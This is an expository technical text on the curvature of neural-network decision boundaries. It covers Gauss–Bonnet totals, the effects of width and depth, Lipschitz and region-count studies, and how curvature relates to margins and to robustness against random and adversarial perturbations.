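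The total Gaussian curvature is fixed by the boundary's topology, so it doesn't measure how wrinkled the boundary is. The boundary could grow a thin finger towards a data point, which is the kind of feature behind the curvature explanation of adversarial examples. If the finger has a round tip of radius 0.01, the Gaussian curvature there is 10,000, and the tip adds $2\pi$ to the total. The straight sides add nothing, and the saddle-shaped flare at the base, where the Gaussian curvature is negative, subtracts $2\pi$. The total is still $4\pi$, however many such fingers the boundary grows.

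Liu and Shen could have detected wrinkles by adding up the absolute value of $K$ over the same triangles. The total is $4\pi$ for a convex surface, and each finger adds about $4\pi$ more. Wrinkles also increase surface area, whose higher-dimensional counterpart *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) measures.

The total does not even determine the boundary's topology when the boundary has several pieces. Liu notes that a torus gives the same total as a sphere together with a two-holed doughnut, since $2 - 2 = 0$.

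In higher dimensions the method relies on the Gauss–Bonnet–Chern theorem, which replaces $K$ with a more complicated expression built from the Riemann tensor. nLab's *Gauss-Bonnet theorem* states the theorem for compact manifolds of even dimension. The boundary of a CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,071 dimensions, an odd number, so the formula does not apply to it. Closed manifolds of odd dimension all have an Euler characteristic of zero, so we would learn nothing from computing it. Where the formula does apply, Liu and Shen acknowledge two obstacles: the number of terms grows exponentially with the dimension, and the integral is high-dimensional. They report no experiment with more than three inputs.

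### Does the number of parameters enter the formula?

Liu and Shen trained one network, with three inputs and 40 hidden units, and did not vary its size. It has $120 + 40 + 40 + 1 = 201$ parameters for 1,200 training points, and it did not fit all of the points. By the usual rough standard of more parameters than data points, it is far from overparametrised.

Nothing in the curvature formula suggests that adding parameters makes a boundary more curved. The table compares some variations on the nine-parameter network, with curvature measured where each boundary crosses the diagonal.

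| Score | Parameters | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| $\tanh x + \tanh y$ | 9 | 0 |
| $\tanh x + \tanh y - 1$ | 9 | 0.71 |
| $\tanh 10x + \tanh 10y - 1$ | 9 | 7.1 |
| $\tanh x + \tanh y + \tanh(x + y) - 1$ | 13 | 0.20 |
| $\tanh x + \tanh y - 1$, with the first unit split into 100 copies | 405 | 0.71 |

Multiplying the hidden weights by 10 shrinks the whole curve by a factor of 10 and makes it bend 10 times as sharply, without adding parameters. The third unit in the 13-parameter network lowers the curvature because its weight vector is perpendicular to the boundary at the diagonal, so the unit only makes the score steeper there. In the last row, each of the 100 copies has one hundredth of the original output weight, so the network computes exactly the same function as before with 45 times as many parameters.

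The examples show that parameter count does not determine curvature, but the two could still be related in practice. Extra units make more complicated boundaries possible, and training might tend to produce them. A formula for fixed weights cannot show whether it does, because that depends on which weights training finds.

Other researchers have compared the topology of decision boundaries in untrained networks of different sizes. *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions* (2022) computes the Betti numbers of ReLU networks' boundaries, which count a boundary's separate pieces and its holes of each dimension, and whose alternating sum is the Euler characteristic. In shallow networks, the topology changed very little as the width grew. It varied more in deep networks, and appeared to change with width when those networks had more than two inputs.

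Liu and Shen rely on two earlier papers, which they cite as showing "a strong relation" between small curvature and adversarial robustness. They did not attack their own network or measure its margins, although their data would have made the margins easy to judge. Every point on the inner sphere has a counterpart in the other class exactly one unit further out. If the network classifies both points correctly, the decision boundary must cross the segment between them, so their two margins can add up to at most 1.

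## Do more parameters make the boundary more curved?

A large network can represent boundaries that a small one cannot, but this does not imply that its boundary is more curved when its weights are random, or that training gives it a highly curved one. The curvature explanation of adversarial examples depends on the boundary that training produces, since people attack trained networks. But the mathematics is much clearer for what networks can represent and for random weights. In both cases, the effect of extra parameters depends heavily on whether they add width or depth.

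### What extra units make possible

Suppose the boundary between two classes is the graph of a function, $y = g(x)$, where $g$ is a ReLU network with one hidden layer of $m$ units:

$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i \max(0,\, w_i x + b_i).$$

The score $f(x, y) = g(x) - y$ has exactly this boundary. It is also a network with one hidden layer, because two more units can pass $y$ through unchanged: $y = \max(0, y) - \max(0, -y)$.

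Unit $i$ switches on or off at $x = -b_i/w_i$, and the slope of $g$ changes there by $a_i|w_i|$. The boundary therefore has at most $m$ folds, and each new unit can add one. As with the 100-sided polygon earlier, having more folds does not necessarily make them sharper.

Extra units matter more for boundaries that bend back and forth. For example, $g(x) = 0.1\sin(2\pi k x)$ has $k$ full waves between 0 and 1. At a crest the slope is zero, so the curvature is $|g''| = 0.1\,(2\pi k)^2$, which is about 3.95 for one wave and 395 for ten. A network needs a fixed number of units per wave to follow the curve closely, so ten times as many units can produce a hundred times the curvature with waves of the same height.

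Width also limits how often a boundary can cross a straight line. *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If $N_a$ and $N_b$ units are on at two inputs, the straight segment between the inputs passes through at most $N_a + N_b + 2$ regions, where a region is an unbroken stretch with the same predicted class. Each unit switches at most once along the segment, and a unit that switches is on at exactly one end, so at most $N_a + N_b$ units switch. If $s$ units switch, the score along the segment has at most $s + 1$ straight pieces. Each piece crosses zero at most once, so there are at most $s + 2$ regions.

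The number of straight pieces can grow much faster with depth than with width. The graph of $t(x) = 2\max(0, x) - 4\max(0, x - \tfrac12)$ has a single tooth between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, rising from 0 to 1 and falling back to 0. Each time $t$ is applied again to the output, the number of teeth doubles. Ten layers of two units each therefore produce 512 teeth, or 1,024 straight pieces. A network with one hidden layer would need at least 1,023 units to produce the same graph, because each unit adds at most one bend.

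### Curves in a random deep network

The tooth function needs carefully chosen weights. Poole and colleagues asked whether typical deep networks, which they took to mean random ones, compute functions that are just as complicated. In their networks, each weight is an independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, where $N$ is the width of the previous layer, and the biases are Gaussian with variance $\sigma_b^2$. Dividing the weight variance by $N$ keeps the typical size of each unit's input the same for any network width.

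Every unit then adds up a large number of independent terms, so in a wide layer the units' inputs follow a bell curve around zero. A single number describes this curve, the mean square $q$ of the inputs. Physicists call this a mean-field approximation, because it replaces the effect of many individual parts with an average. If $\phi$ is the activation and $z$ a standard Gaussian variable, then $q$ changes from one layer to the next according to

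$$q^{l} = \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\sqrt{q^{l-1}}\, z)^2\big] + \sigma_b^2.$$

It approaches a fixed value $q^*$, often within four layers.

The next step is to follow two inputs that start very close together. Each layer changes the squared distance between them by an average factor of

$$\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\, z)^2\big].$$

Poole and colleagues call a network ordered if $\chi_1$ is below 1, so that nearby inputs converge as they pass through the layers, and chaotic if $\chi_1$ is above 1, so that they move apart. Large weights tend to make the network chaotic, and large biases tend to make it ordered. For tanh units with $\sigma_w = 4$ and $\sigma_b = 0.3$, the setting in most of their simulations, the formulas give $q^* \approx 12.6$ and $\chi_1 \approx 2.4$, so a small distance grows by a factor of $\sqrt{\chi_1} \approx 1.5$ per layer.

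Stretching by itself does not make anything more curved. A circle that doubles in size becomes twice as long and half as curved, and its direction still turns through one full revolution. To find out whether a network also bends what it stretches, Poole and colleagues sent a circle of inputs through it and tracked the shape of its image in each layer. Let $g^l$ be the squared speed at which the image moves as the input goes around the circle, and $\kappa_l$ the curvature of the image, both rescaled to remove their trivial dependence on width. Then

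$$g^{l} = \chi_1\, g^{l-1}, \qquad \kappa_l^2 = \frac{3\chi_2}{\chi_1^2} + \frac{\kappa_{l-1}^2}{\chi_1},$$

where $\chi_2$ has the same form as $\chi_1$ but with the second derivative of the activation. The stretching weakens the existing curvature, and the bend in the activation function adds new curvature.

Multiplying the two equations together shows what happens overall. The product $\kappa_l^2 g^l$ is the squared rate at which the curve's direction turns, and it obeys

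$$\kappa_l^2\, g^{l} = \kappa_{l-1}^2\, g^{l-1} + \frac{3\chi_2}{\chi_1}\, g^{l-1}.$$

Each layer preserves the total turning in the curve's direction and adds more, in proportion to how far the previous layers have stretched the curve. In an ordered network, the stretching factor is below 1, so the additions shrink and the total stays finite. In a chaotic network, the additions grow exponentially. With $\sigma_w = 4$ and $\sigma_b = 0.3$, the curvature levels off at about 1.3, but the curve grows so long that after ten more layers its direction has turned through the equivalent of about 350 revolutions.

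None of these equations includes the width, so Poole and colleagues conclude that global curvature, the total turning along the curve, grows exponentially with depth but not with width. Their simulations with 1,000 units per layer agree closely with the theory. They also prove that, whatever its weights, a network with one hidden layer of tanh units can lengthen the circle, on the rescaled measure, by at most a constant multiple of the square root of its width.

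The result depends on the weights shrinking as the network widens. If the variance of each weight stayed fixed, $\sigma_w^2$ would grow in proportion to the width, and widening could turn an ordered network into a chaotic one. Standard initialisation schemes shrink the weights with width, partly to avoid this.

### From hidden curves to the decision boundary

The equations above follow a curve of inputs forwards through the network, but we have to trace a decision boundary backwards. The last layer computes a weighted sum, so the boundary is flat in the space of the last hidden layer's outputs and becomes curved when we trace it back to the inputs.

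Poole and colleagues have no equation for this direction, so they measured the curvature in simulations. They adjusted random points until the score was zero and computed the principal curvatures of the boundary there. The four largest and the four most negative principal curvatures, averaged over many points, grew exponentially as they traced the boundary back through more layers. They report that their simulation results were "mostly insensitive to width", but they do not plot boundary curvature against width.

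Parameter count predicts curvature poorly in these networks. An eleventh layer adds about a million parameters to a network with ten layers of 1,000 units and makes the boundary more curved. Doubling the width of all ten layers adds nearly thirty million parameters but leaves the typical curvature about the same.

### Why width cancels out with one hidden layer

With one hidden layer, we can derive the effect of width on the boundary directly. Take the score

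$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\, \sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

with a smooth activation $\sigma$. The output weights $a_i$ are independent, with mean zero and variance $1/m$. The hidden weights and biases are independent of them and come from a distribution that does not depend on $m$. The gradient and the Hessian are

$$\nabla f = \sum_i a_i \sigma_i'\, w_i, \qquad H = \sum_i a_i \sigma_i''\, w_i w_i^{\top}.$$

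Squaring the gradient gives a double sum over pairs of units. The terms for two different units average to zero, because their output weights are independent with mean zero. The remaining $m$ terms each carry a factor of $1/m$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla f \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma'(w \cdot x + b)^2\, \lVert w \rVert^2\big].$$

In the same way, for any fixed direction $v$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,(v^{\top} H v)^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma''(w \cdot x + b)^2\, (w \cdot v)^4\big].$$

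The right-hand sides do not contain the width $m$. The curvature of the boundary along $v$ is $-v^{\top}Hv$ divided by the length of the gradient, so its typical size does not grow with $m$. As $m$ increases, the score, gradient and Hessian at a point become jointly Gaussian, and the distribution of curvatures converges to a fixed limit.

Giving the output weights variance 1 instead of $1/m$ would only multiply the score by $\sqrt m$. The boundary would stay the same, but the larger Lipschitz constant would make a wide network look worse than a narrow one.

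Width does limit how many directions the boundary can bend in. The Hessian is a sum of $m$ terms, each of which bends the score in a single direction, $w_i$, so at most $m$ of the principal curvatures can be nonzero. With CIFAR-10 images and 100 hidden units, the boundary is flat in at least 2,971 of its 3,071 directions.

The expected sum of the squared eigenvalues of $H$ is $\mathbb{E}[\sigma''^2 \lVert w \rVert^4]$, which also does not depend on $m$. Widening the network from 100 to 1,000 units thus spreads the same total over about ten times as many directions, and the typical nonzero curvature falls by a factor of about three. In this model, extra width makes the boundary bend in more directions but less sharply in each, until the number of units approaches the number of inputs.

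### What training does to the slope

Results about random weights can't be assumed to hold after training, even for very wide networks, because training can greatly change how steep the network's function is. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer of either 256 or 65,536 units on MNIST1D, a small benchmark whose inputs have 40 numbers each. The narrow network has 12,800 parameters and the wide one about 3.3 million. During training, the steepest slope at any training point grew by a factor of 63 in the narrow network and 40 in the wide one.

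Most measurements of how trained networks change with width concern the Lipschitz constant. Computing it exactly is infeasible for large networks, so researchers bound it from below by the steepest slope at the training points and from above by the product of each layer's largest stretching factor.

The lower bound seems to be much closer to the true steepest slope than the upper bound is. In a two-dimensional test problem, Khromov and Singh found a lower bound of 135.8 and an upper bound of 389.1, while a search over a million points in the input space found a steepest slope of 144.2. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet, the two bounds differ by about 40 orders of magnitude, so the upper bound is almost meaningless as an estimate.

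Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, measured the root-mean-square slope over the training points. They trained convolutional networks and ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with up to 20% of the training labels randomly changed. The networks' four stages had $\omega$, $2\omega$, $4\omega$ and $8\omega$ channels (the convolutional counterpart of units), with $\omega$ ranging from 1 to 64. To isolate the effect of size, they left out weight decay and batch normalisation, which also affect how smooth the network is.

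In every case, the slope increased with width up to the interpolation threshold and then decreased, closely following the test error through its double descent. Vision transformers showed the same pattern, as did the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

Khromov and Singh found the same rise and fall in five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, for the lower bound, the upper bound and the average slope. They got similar results with other architectures, datasets and losses. On CIFAR-10 they also shuffled varying fractions of the training labels, from none to all. The slope rose and then fell with width at every level of shuffling, and the widest networks fitted even completely random labels more smoothly than narrower ones did. These results support the common view that spare parameters let a network pass smoothly through its training data, whereas a network with barely enough parameters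 must bend sharply to fit it.

Gamba and colleagues offer a partial explanation, based on a link between a network's sensitivity to its inputs and its sensitivity to its parameters. Let $W$ be the first layer's weight matrix and $\delta$ the gradient of the score with respect to the first layer's weighted sums. The gradient with respect to the input is $W^{\top}\delta$, and the gradient with respect to $W$ is $\delta x^{\top}$, whose size is $\lVert\delta\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert$. It follows that

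$$\lVert \nabla_x f \rVert \;\le\; \frac{\lVert W \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert}\; \lVert \nabla_W f \rVert.$$

If the score is not very sensitive to small changes in the parameters that training finds, it cannot be very sensitive to the inputs either, unless the first layer's weights are large. Gamba and colleagues connect this to the curvature of the loss in parameter space, which also peaked near the interpolation threshold and fell as the networks became wider. That curvature does not directly measure how the decision boundary bends, but it may help explain why training makes wide networks smoother.

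There is separate theoretical work on how small the Lipschitz constant can be for a given number of parameters, which a later section covers.

### Can the slope fall while the curvature rises?

The boundary's curvature is a second derivative divided by a first, while the Lipschitz constant measures first derivatives. If the gradient shrinks and the Hessian stays the same, the curvature goes up, so the falling Lipschitz constant is not evidence that wider networks have flatter boundaries.

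For example, the score $f(x, y) = sy - x^2$ has the parabola $y = x^2/s$ as its boundary. At the origin, the gradient has length $s$ and the boundary has curvature $2/s$. Reducing $s$ from 10 to 1 makes the score a tenth as steep and the boundary ten times as curved there.

The usual training loss is cross-entropy, the many-class version of the logistic loss. A network that already classifies every training example correctly can keep lowering this loss by scaling up all its scores, which raises the Lipschitz constant without moving the boundary. Khromov and Singh point out that the loss only reaches its minimum as the parameters grow without limit. They saw a similar increase in the Lipschitz constant with a squared-error loss, so scaling probably doesn't explain all of the increase, but it could still account for part of the difference between two networks trained for the same time.

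The slopes above were measured at training points, whereas the boundary's curvature depends on derivatives at the boundary. In Khromov and Singh's two-dimensional problem, the score was steepest near the boundary, which the training points happened to surround closely. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, it is less clear how well slopes at the training images represent those at the boundary.

### Counting the regions

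Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, measured directly how a network's width affects its decision boundary. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with widths from $k = 1$ to the standard $k = 64$, once with correct labels and once with random wrong labels on 20% of the training images. They then took the plane through three training images and counted the connected regions into which the classifier divides the part of the plane around them. Their fragmentation score is the average of this count over 1,000 sets of three images.

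With wrong labels in the training set, the fragmentation score peaked sharply near $k = 10$, roughly where the networks first fit the training data. By $k = 20$, the score had already dropped and the boundaries looked smooth. The network with $k = 64$ has fewer regions than the one with $k = 10$, even though it has about forty times as many parameters, since the number of weights in a convolutional layer grows with the square of its width. With correct labels, Somepalli and colleagues still detected a peak, near $k = 7$, but the boundaries in their plots changed little after $k = 4$.

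Somepalli and colleagues give good evidence that the extra regions at the threshold are not small islands that the network needs around the mislabelled images in order to fit them. The widest networks also fit almost all of these images, but with fewer regions. The regions at the threshold also changed from one training run to the next, while very narrow and very wide networks learned similar boundaries each time. At $k = 10$, the mislabelled images sat just inside the boundary of their own regions, and at $k = 64$ they were near the middle.

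Somepalli and colleagues also measured how far they could move each of 5,000 images in random directions before the predicted class changed. The median distance increased with width from $k = 10$ onwards, even for mislabelled images. However, the distance in a random direction can be many times the margin, so this does not show that wide networks have larger margins.

Li and colleagues counted regions in a simpler way, along the straight segment between two training images. Their average for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was 1.13 before training, when the network gives almost every input the same label, and about 3.3 afterwards. Across nine architectures, the averages ranged from 2 to 20. Li and colleagues also varied the learning rate, batch size and weight decay. Higher learning rates and smaller batches led to fewer regions. For each of their three main networks, the number of regions had a correlation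 of 0.98 with the generalisation gap, which is the difference between the error on new images and the error on training images.

They did not vary width systematically, but their theorem suggests why it might not matter much. It concerns a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ on $N$ examples that all have length at least $r$. As shown above, the number of active units limits the number of regions on a segment. Li and colleagues show that the number of active units in turn cannot be large unless the loss is sharply curved in parameter space. Experiments with gradient descent have found that this curvature tends to hover around $2/\eta$, and if we assume that it does, the average number of regions is at most of order

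$$\frac{N}{r^2\eta}.$$

The bound does not depend on the network's width. A very wide network could have an enormous number of regions, but gradient descent with a large step size cannot converge to the weights that would produce them. The factor $N$ makes the bound very loose for a dataset with 50,000 images, so the bound explains the direction of the learning-rate effect better than it explains the actual number of regions.

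### What region counts miss

A region count reflects the boundary's shape more directly than a Lipschitz constant does, and rescaling the scores does not change it. But it does not measure curvature. The network $\tanh(x + 2) - \tanh(x - 2) - 1$ from the previous section has three regions, yet both of its boundary lines are straight. Conversely, a boundary covered in tiny, sharp waves counts as a single crossing if the segment crosses it only once.

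Segments and planes between training images also show how the classifier divides up the space on a much larger scale than that of adversarial perturbations. If each colour value has a standard deviation of about 0.25, two CIFAR-10 images are typically about 20 apart, forty times the length of a fairly large adversarial perturbation. Plots on this scale can easily miss a narrow bulge of the boundary towards an image, especially since they cover only one or two dimensions and an attacker searches thousands.

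Yao (2022) goes further, arguing in *The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component* that well-trained deep networks have no complex boundary structure at all. Yao trained VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and took the 512 features that its last layer receives for each image of a cat or a dog. When these features were plotted along their two directions of greatest variation, the boundary between the classes was approximately straight. Irregular structures appeared late in training, when accuracy on the training images was around 99%, and then vanished.

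This is very weak evidence about the boundary in the input space. The last layer of VGG19 computes a weighted sum of its 512 features, so the boundary between cats and dogs in the feature space is exactly flat throughout training, whatever the earlier layers do. The irregularities must come from the reduction from 512 dimensions to two, in which each plotted point represents the average of several nearby images. Yao's plots do show that training separates the two classes well in feature space. But a flat boundary at the last layer can coexist with an exponentially curved one at the input, as it does in Poole and colleagues' random networks.

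### The missing measurement

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured the curvature of the decision boundary while varying the width of trained networks. In the closest recent work, Paiton and colleagues compared principal curvatures across training methods, places on the boundary and subspaces of the input. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* measured the volume of space near the boundary while varying dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. In convolutional networks, performance on new data was best near a local minimum of this volume around the training set. In fully connected networks, the relationship depended on the dataset and the training method.

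The experiment looks feasible. For a CIFAR-10 image, the Hessian has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, or about 9.4 million, which a computer can handle easily. One could train the same family of ResNet-18s as Somepalli and colleagues, with widths on both sides of the interpolation threshold and a smooth activation in place of ReLU. For each network, one could then find the closest boundary point to each of a fixed set of images and compute the principal curvatures there.

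A comparison of curvature across network widths would need to account for the margin. A sphere centred on an image has a margin equal to its radius $R$ and a curvature of $1/R$, so doubling the margin halves the curvature without changing the shape. If margins grow with width, curvature could fall for this reason alone. Multiplying the curvature by the margin removes this effect, since the product is 1 for a sphere of any size. The product would therefore show whether wider networks have boundaries of a different shape.

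## Does a curved boundary lie closer to the data?

The curvature explanation of adversarial examples assumes that a highly curved boundary passes closer to the data than a flat one would. Curvature alone does not determine this distance, because a boundary can bend sharply and stay far from an input, or be flat and almost touch it. Curvature does affect how many directions lead from an input to the boundary within a short distance.

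### A sharp wave and a flat line

Suppose the boundary is the wave $y = 0.01\sin(100x)$ and a data point lies one unit above the $x$-axis. At each crest, the wave has a curvature of $0.01 \times 100^2 = 100$, as sharp as a circle of radius 0.01. But the wave never rises more than 0.01 above the axis, so the point's margin is at least 0.99. The flat boundary $y = 0$ would give a margin of 1, so the curved boundary reduces the margin by at most 1%. The boundary $y = 0.999$ is also flat, but it lies only 0.001 from the same point.

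Suppose a decision boundary follows the wave $y = \sin(kx)/k$. Its curvature reaches $k$, but it stays within $1/k$ of the axis. As $k$ grows, the maximum curvature increases without limit while the boundary approaches a straight line, so curvature alone can't determine the margin.

How far a bend moves a boundary depends on its width as well as its curvature. A shallow arc of curvature $\kappa$ and width $w$ rises by about $\kappa w^2/8$. Each half-wave in the example is only about 0.03 wide, so it rises very little. An arc with a curvature of 0.1 and a width of 2 rises by 0.05, five times as far as the wave, though its curvature is a thousandth of the wave's.

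Flat boundaries close to the data also occur in less contrived problems. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) describes a task in which the average inputs of the two classes are 0.2 apart, however many dimensions the inputs have. Any linear classifier that makes no mistakes on this task has an average margin of at most 0.1.

### A limit at the nearest point

Curvature and margin are not completely unrelated, because the boundary cannot bend too tightly around an input at the point nearest to it. Put this nearest point at the origin and the input at height $r$ above it, so that $r$ is the margin. In a slice through both points, the boundary is approximately the parabola $y = \kappa s^2/2$, where $s$ is the sideways distance and positive $\kappa$ means bending around the input. The squared distance from the input to a point on the parabola is

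$$s^2 + \left(r - \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa s^2\right)^2 = r^2 + (1 - \kappa r)\,s^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\kappa^2 s^4.$$

If $\kappa r$ were greater than 1, the middle term would be negative, and points slightly to the side would be closer than $r$, so the origin would not be the nearest point. The principal curvatures at the nearest point therefore cannot exceed $1/r$, the limit noted earlier from Paiton and colleagues.

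A principal curvature of $+50$ at the nearest boundary point therefore implies a margin of at most 0.02. High curvature at that point implies a small margin, but the converse is false because low curvature is compatible with any margin.

There is no such limit on negative curvature. The wave's crests bulge towards the data point and have a curvature of −100 as seen from there, while its troughs have a curvature of +100. For a data point one unit above the axis, the nearest boundary point can be a crest but never the bottom of a trough, because the trough's curvature far exceeds the limit of about 1. The thin finger from the discussion of total curvature would also have a negatively curved tip if it pointed towards an input. The tip could be arbitrarily close to the input while bringing the boundary close in very few directions.

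### How soon other directions reach the boundary

Curvature matters more when we leave the input in some direction other than the shortest one. If that direction makes an angle $\theta$ with the shortest route, a path of length $t$ ends at a sideways distance of $t\sin\theta$ and a height of $r - t\cos\theta$. It meets the parabola when

$$r - t\cos\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\, t^2 \sin^2\theta.$$

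For $r = 1$ and an angle of 60 degrees, this becomes $1 - t/2 = 3\kappa t^2/8$. A flat boundary gives $t = 2$, while $\kappa = 1$, the largest value possible at this margin, gives $t \approx 1.10$. With $\kappa = -1$ the equation has no solution, so the path never reaches the boundary. All three boundaries have the same margin, but their curvature determines whether an attacker limited to this direction can cross the boundary and how far they must move.

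The table shows the distance to the boundary, as a multiple of the margin, for several angles.

| Angle from the shortest route | $\kappa r = 1$ | Flat | $\kappa r = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30° | 1.01 | 1.15 | 1.46 |
| 60° | 1.10 | 2 | never |
| 80° | 1.27 | 5.8 | never |
| 89.0° | 1.40 | 55 | never |

These ratios depend only on the product $\kappa r$, since scaling the whole picture leaves them unchanged. The last row shows a typical random direction for a CIFAR-10 image, at an angle of 88.97 degrees. Even a slight bend has a large effect at this angle, and a $\kappa r$ of only 0.001 reduces the distance from 55 margins to about 30.

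This calculation depends on the boundary's curvature in the slice that contains the random direction. In high dimensions, this slice usually mixes all the principal curvatures, and its curvature is on average the mean curvature. If one principal curvature has the maximum value $1/r$ and the other 3,070 are zero, the mean is $1/(3071r)$, and a typical random direction reaches the boundary after 41 margins instead of 55. If ten principal curvatures have that maximum value, it reaches the boundary after about 20. The mean curvature is therefore the right summary for random noise.

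These figures assume that the boundary keeps bending the same way far from the nearest point, which a real boundary may not do. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show several slices through one network's boundary near the same image. The boundary is highly curved in some slices and flat in one. In a slice along two random directions, the boundary is very far from the image.

If a boundary is flat, moving at right angles to the shortest route never reaches it, so the distances in such directions test flatness. Paiton and colleagues repeatedly searched for the closest boundary point, each time in a direction at right angles to all the previous ones. For the network with standard training, the boundary was within 0.25 for 98 of the 100 images along the first direction and for 89 along the tenth. They found 50 such directions for every image and stopped the search there.

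CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so an image's class can border at most nine others. If all nine boundaries were flat, an exact search would find at most nine directions. The search was approximate, so it could have found a few more, but 50 seems too many to explain this way. Some boundaries probably bend around the images or have further pieces in other directions.

### Random noise and the square root of the dimension

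Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a general result about how curvature affects the distance to the boundary in random directions. At each boundary point, they take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and lies entirely within one class region, then do the same on the other side and keep the smaller radius. They define the curvature of the whole boundary as one over the smallest radius across all points.

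This definition gives zero for a flat boundary and $1/R$ for a sphere of radius $R$. The result is at least the absolute value of every principal curvature, and can be much larger, because a ball also has to fit between separate parts of the boundary. For example, the boundary of the network $\tanh(x + 2) - \tanh(x - 2) - 1$ is two straight lines about 4 apart, so its principal curvature is zero. The largest ball that fits between the lines has a radius of about 2, so Fawzi and colleagues' definition gives a curvature of about 0.5. *Weyl-type bounds for Steklov eigenvalues* (2016), which addresses a different problem in analysis, includes a related condition that every point within some distance $h$ of a boundary has only one nearest boundary point. Under this condition, no positive principal curvature exceeds $1/h$.

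Their theorem covers attackers with different degrees of control over the direction of the perturbation. Each attacker finds the shortest successful perturbation within a random $m$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional input space. With $m = 1$, the direction is random and the attacker chooses only the length and sign. With $m = d$, the attacker is a full adversary and can use the shortest route to the boundary.

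If the boundary is flat, the attacker's best direction is the projection of the shortest route onto the subspace. Projecting a unit vector onto a random $m$-dimensional subspace leaves a length of about $\sqrt{m/d}$, so the attacker needs a perturbation about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the margin. For a single random direction, this factor is $\sqrt{d}$, or about 55 for CIFAR-10. For a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, it is only about 10, so an attacker limited to a small random subspace can still succeed with a fairly small perturbation.

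The theorem extends this to curved boundaries. In the two-class case, write $r$ for the margin, $r_S$ for the length of the shortest successful perturbation in the subspace, and $\kappa$ for the inscribed-ball curvature. If

$$\kappa r \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta_2}\,\frac{m}{d},$$

then with high probability

$$0.875\sqrt{\zeta_1}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} \;\le\; \frac{r_S}{r} \;\le\; 1.45\sqrt{\zeta_2}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}.$$

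$\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ depend on $m$ and on the chosen probability of failure, but not on $d$. Both are close to 1 for large $m$. For a single random direction the range is much wider. Even with a flat boundary and CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the constants for a 90% guarantee allow a distance anywhere from 17 to about 1,800 margins. An exact calculation puts the middle 90% of random directions between about 28 and 880 margins, with a median of 82. The factor of 55 is therefore only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

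The proof replaces the real boundary with two balls that touch it at the nearest point, one on each side. A perturbation that reaches the far ball must have crossed the boundary, which gives the upper bound. One that stays inside the near ball can't have crossed it, which gives the lower bound. Each bound is then the distance to a circle at a given angle $\theta$. Fawzi and colleagues show that this differs from the distance to a straight line by a fraction of at most a constant times $\kappa r\tan^2\theta$, provided that this quantity is small. For a random direction, $\tan^2\theta$ is roughly the dimension $d$, so the permitted curvature shrinks as $d$ grows.

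For single directions, the curvature condition with the same constants requires a radius of curvature about 17 million times the margin for CIFAR-10. Much of this strictness comes from allowing for directions that happen to be almost parallel to the boundary, but the earlier calculation shows that curvature with a radius of a thousand margins can have a large effect. For a random subspace with a tenth of the dimensions, the required radius is only about 62 margins.

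Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on four networks, using 1,000 images for each and subspaces with a hundredth to a quarter as many dimensions as the input. They divided the measured ratio $r_S/r$ by $\sqrt{d/m}$, so a perfect prediction would give 1. The averages were between 1.00 and 1.10. They also built a subspace from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", and found a combination of these copies that changed a network's answer but was invisible in the image.

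They take the close agreement as evidence that the boundaries have low curvature. But they did not compute curvature as they had defined it, which is hard in high dimensions, and instead plotted slices through random directions. The curvature in such a slice is usually close to the mean curvature, which can hide a few sharply curved directions. The experiments support flatness in most directions, but they don't rule out high curvature in the few that matter most to an attacker. The next section covers measured curvatures and universal perturbations, which are single perturbations that fool a network on many images. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) gives curvature a larger role in these.

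The theorem shows that low curvature makes random noise much less harmful than an adversarial perturbation. It takes the margin as given, so it doesn't establish whether the adversarial perturbation is long or short.

### A rough boundary can behave like a flat one

The wave $y = 0.01\sin(100x)$ is practically a straight line from one unit away, but it fails Fawzi and colleagues' curvature condition by a wide margin. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) replaced that condition with one that such a boundary can meet. The new condition requires only that the boundary near the input lie between two parallel planes, at distances $(1 - \gamma)r$ and $(1 + \gamma)r$ from the input. The boundary may have any shape between the planes, including the folds of a ReLU network.

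For a flat boundary, $\gamma$ is zero, and for a data point directly above a crest of the wave, it is about 0.02. The result for random noise is the same as for a flat boundary, except that the lower limit is multiplied by $1 - \gamma$ and the upper limit by $1 + \gamma$. If the wave extends unchanged in 3,070 further dimensions, its curvature of 100 alters the limits by only 2%, because they depend on how far the boundary departs from a plane.

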